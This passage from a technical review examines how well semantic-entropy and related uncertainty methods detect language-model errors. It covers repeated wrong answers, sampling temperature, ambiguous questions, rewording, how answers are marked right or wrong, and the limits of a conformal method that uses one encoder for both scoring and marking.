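The practical effect depends on how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. It sampled eight more answers to every question that a model had got wrong and to a random subset of those it had got right, then weighted the results to represent the full set. Qwen3-8B was unanimously wrong on 19% of questions, Gemma-2-9B on 14% and Llama-3.1-8B on 5%. Llama made more errors than Qwen overall (about 40% of answers, compared with about 30%), but only one in eight of its errors was unanimous, compared with 63% of Qwen's.

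AUROC is an average over wrong answers. If a share c of the errors are repeated, then

overall AUROC = c × AUROC for repeated errors + (1 − c) × AUROC for varying errors

On SciQ, Llama's AUROC is 0.46 for repeated errors and 0.88 for other errors. At those values, the overall AUROC is 0.83 if one error in eight is repeated and 0.62 if 63% are. A method can therefore look good with one model and poor with another of similar size, even if the encoder makes no mistakes. There seem to be no published counts of repeated errors for the strongest models of 2026.

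Some errors may be less fixed than they appear. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) looked for wrong answers in which the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20% at one point in the response. These made up 16% of errors for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 47% for one with 70 billion. More random sampling might reveal many of these errors.

### What the samples leave out

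Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers differ in a single token, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. The temperature determines how often the right answer appears.

| Sampling temperature | Probability of the right answer | Chance that ten samples miss it |
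|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 4% |

With 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, Tan and colleagues' procedure would count this error as self-consistent about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% at a temperature of 1. Some of the errors they counted as repeated may therefore come from the temperature as well as the model.

Raising the temperature isn't a complete solution, because it makes right answers vary more too. The best temperature is the one at which right and wrong answers differ most in how much they vary, and it may not be the same for every model. *Visual Semantic Entropy* lists sensitivity to temperature among its limitations. Published studies use different temperatures, such as 0.5 in Grewal and colleagues' experiments and 0.7 in *Confidently Wrong*, which makes their results harder to compare.

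Small samples also miss rare meanings. A meaning with a probability of 5% is absent from 10 samples about 60% of the time and from 20 samples about 36% of the time. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Estimating uncertainty from a small number of samples makes the score noisy. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the true semantic entropy is 0.20. With ten samples, the discrete version gives 0 about 60% of the time and 0.33 about 32% of the time. Two questions can therefore get quite different scores even when the model is equally unsure about both. McCabe and colleagues' correction for missing meanings can't help when all ten responses agree, because its estimate of the number of meanings is then exactly one.

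### Questions with many good answers

Answers can also differ because a question has many right answers. When asked to name a British city, a model may name ten different cities in ten samples, all of them right. When asked where an obscure clockmaker was born, it may also name ten cities, at least nine of them wrong. A perfect encoder would treat the two sets of responses alike, and semantic entropy would be 2.30 for both. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) argues that semantic entropy confuses diversity with uncertainty in this way.

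Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric if more knowledge wouldn't remove it. A question with several possible meanings causes aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a perfect model can't resolve the ambiguity. The remedies differ. A user could look up the clockmaker's birthplace, but an ambiguous question needs clarification, and the request for any British city needs no remedy.

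*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, cites evidence that standard uncertainty methods get much worse when questions are ambiguous. One response is to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trained models to predict errors from uncertainty scores and found that adding information about ambiguity improved the predictions for every language model, dataset and uncertainty measure it tested. The best AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.904. Some of the error-prediction models need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. Walha and colleagues' method generates clarified versions of the question instead, which avoids the need for such labels but requires many more samples.

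Results on benchmarks such as TriviaQA probably understate how often disagreement between answers fails to measure uncertainty. Most questions in these benchmarks have one accepted answer, whereas requests for advice, examples or recommendations usually have many.

### Changing the question or the image

Rewording a question can reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The model answered about 2,000 questions, always picking the most likely token, so asking again with the same wording would normally have repeated every answer. It then answered them again with an opening such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the opening and the dataset, 83% to 90% of right answers stayed the same, compared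 with 33% to 48% of wrong ones. Confident and hesitant openings worked about equally well.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies confident errors by rewording the question. It calls an error a semantic illusion if at least one rewording leads to the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. The test shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all, which samples from a single wording may not reveal.

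Rewording the question is a less suitable way to measure uncertainty about an image, because a model may change its answer in response to the new words even if the picture is clear. *Visual Semantic Entropy* tested this by combining several wordings of each question with several copies of the image, each with slight random noise. It grouped the answers by meaning and measured the share of each group that came from its most common wording and from its most common image copy. These shares averaged 54.3% and 38.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 37.4% and 34.6% for Gemma 3.

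The wording therefore had more influence than the noise, though only slightly for Gemma 3. Stronger noise might have narrowed the gap. On one dataset, rewording moved the embedding of the question and image by an average cosine distance of 0.056, compared with 0.012 for the noise.

The paper's own method keeps the question fixed and samples one answer for each of ten noisy copies. An entailment classifier groups the answers, and each group gets one representative answer. The uncertainty is

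U = Σ wₖ wₗ d(pₖ, pₗ), over all pairs of different groups

where wₖ is the share of answers in group k, pₖ is its representative and d is the distance in meaning. Differences in wording within a group don't affect the score.

On VILP, where images contradict what the questions lead one to expect, the method's AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL was 0.650, compared with 0.535 for ordinary semantic entropy. For Gemma 3, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.665 and 0.660. Most of the gain seems to come from adding noise rather than from the new formula. On A-OKVQA, whose questions about pictures require general knowledge, adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761, and the full method reached 0.783.

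### How marking errors affect the results

An AUROC also depends on which answers the researchers count as wrong. Kuhn and colleagues' Rouge-L cutoff of 0.3 counts some correct answers as wrong only because they are wordy. Other studies use a cutoff of 0.5 or require a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference answer.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules with human judgments of 900 answers from three small language models, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people's judgments had a kappa of 0.81. The best Rouge-L cutoffs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual ones, and gave a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.48. An entailment classifier with a standard cutoff reached at most 0.05, because a short reference can't entail an answer that adds true details.

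Language models were better judges, but only with the right prompt. GPT-5.4's kappa was between 0.02 and 0.31 when the prompt required the reference to support everything in the answer, and between 0.62 and 0.78 when the prompt penalised only contradictions and false claims.

Marking errors are less harmful if they are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this case. Let A be the true AUROC, r the share of answers marked right that really are right, and w the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula simplifies to

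measured AUROC = 0.5 + (r + w − 1)(A − 0.5)

If r and w are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of the methods stays the same.

The order can change if marking errors are related to the score. Suppose researchers use the same encoder to measure uncertainty and to mark answers, counting an answer as correct if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. Suppose also that the encoder exaggerates differences in wording and barely distinguishes one city name from another. The table gives made-up results for four questions.

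| What the model does | Uncertainty | Cosine with reference | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right city in the same words | 0.05 | 0.95 | Right |
| Gives the right city in varied words | 0.40 | 0.60 | Wrong |
| Alternates between two wrong cities | 0.10 | 0.90 | Right |
| Gives unrelated wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | Wrong |

With accurate marks, the wrong answers have scores of 0.10 and 0.50 and the right ones have 0.05 and 0.40. Three of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. With the encoder's marks, the answers marked wrong have scores of 0.40 and 0.50 and those marked right have 0.05 and 0.10, so the AUROC is 1. Half of the encoder's marks are mistaken, but these mistakes match its mistakes about uncertainty. If the same number of mistakes were unrelated to the score, the formula would give an AUROC of 0.5.

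Santilli and colleagues showed this bias for answer length, using eight uncertainty methods, seven marking rules, four models and four datasets. Longer answers tend to have lower Rouge-L scores. They also have lower total probabilities, which some methods treat as a sign of uncertainty. Length alone was a competitive uncertainty score under marking rules based on word overlap or embeddings, but it ranked last when a language model marked the answers. The language model's marks were among the closest to human judgments on 450 answers.

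*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced Rouge-L marking with GPT-4o mini and remeasured several methods. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ Open. Perplexity is based on the average probability of an answer's tokens, and EigenScore, the INSIDE method, uses the model's internal vectors.

| Method | Rouge-L marks | GPT-4o mini marks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
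| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Rouge-L does not always inflate a method's score. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and moved from last place to first when the new marks replaced Rouge-L.

Both studies measured bias from length. A shared encoder should cause the same type of bias, as in the four-question example, but there seems to be no published measurement of its size.

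### A conformal method that uses one encoder twice

The method that Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi proposed in May 2026, in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, is open to this problem. They embed ten responses with a small MiniLM encoder, group them by cosine similarity and compute an entropy u, scaled between 0 and 1. They mark a response correct if its cosine similarity with the reference, computed from the same embeddings, is above a cutoff. Abdaljalil and colleagues also used MiniLM for both purposes.

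With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for Kuhn and colleagues' semantic entropy. Part of that lead may come from the shared encoder, because the original semantic entropy uses a different model to compare responses. People could test this by marking a sample of the answers.

Karimi and colleagues then increase u if the groups look unreliable, for instance if the largest group is small or loosely packed:

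û = λu / (1 + (λ − 1)u)

Here λ is between 1 and 2. With λ = 1.5, an entropy of 0.50 becomes 0.60. But if all ten responses fall into one group, u and û are both 0 whatever the value of λ, so the adjustment can't detect an error that all ten share.

Their sampling settings make unanimous answers more likely. They use a temperature of 0.3 and discard the least likely tokens once the others reach a total probability of 90%. In the earlier example with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the temperature raises the probability of the more likely answer to 99%. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, it then discards the other answer.

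The formula for u also means that, unless some cosines are negative, u is either 0 or at least 0.92. Each response belongs partly to every group, in proportion to (1 + cosine)/2, where the cosine is between the response and the group's centre. If there are two groups with centres at right angles, a response at the centre of one has a value of 1 for that group and 0.5 for the other, so a third of it counts towards the other group. Even if nine of the ten responses are in one group, u is about 0.95.

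The last step is conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a cutoff with a statistical guarantee for similar new data. Karimi and colleagues take the scores of calibration questions that the model answered correctly and choose a cutoff that accepts a share 1 − α of them. Their theorem guarantees that the method accepts a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

The abstract instead claims a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. The theorem implies that the method will accept at least 450 of the right answers on average, but it would still hold if the method also accepted all 500 wrong ones. With 450 right answers and 500 wrong ones accepted, more than half of the accepted answers would be wrong. In the paper's experiments, the error rate among accepted answers was 8.8% at that setting, but the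 theorem doesn't guarantee this rate, and the measurement relies on the encoder to mark answers as right or wrong.

### Which errors the score is meant to catch

Defenders can reply that these methods were never meant to catch every error. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random choices in sampling. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because it was trained on false data. They call the arbitrary errors confabulations, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses that word for errors that no rewording corrects.

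Tan and colleagues' results support this defence, since semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between answers. But users want to avoid all errors, and they can't tell from a low uncertainty score whether an answer is right or is a repeated error. The score is therefore more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for confirming correct ones.

Other signals can catch some of the errors that disagreement misses. On repeated errors, asking the model whether its own answer is true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors reached 0.75 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why internal vectors can help. A small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer to a maths question in every sample, while its internal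 state resembled those that accompany uncertainty.

Tan and colleagues had a second language model process the same answer and trained another classifier on that model's internal vectors. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer.

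Someone with access only to text could use the same fact more simply, by sampling responses from two models and comparing them both within and across models. Disagreement between the models would expose many of the errors that one model repeats, but it would also raise the estimated uncertainty of a right answer whenever the other model is wrong.
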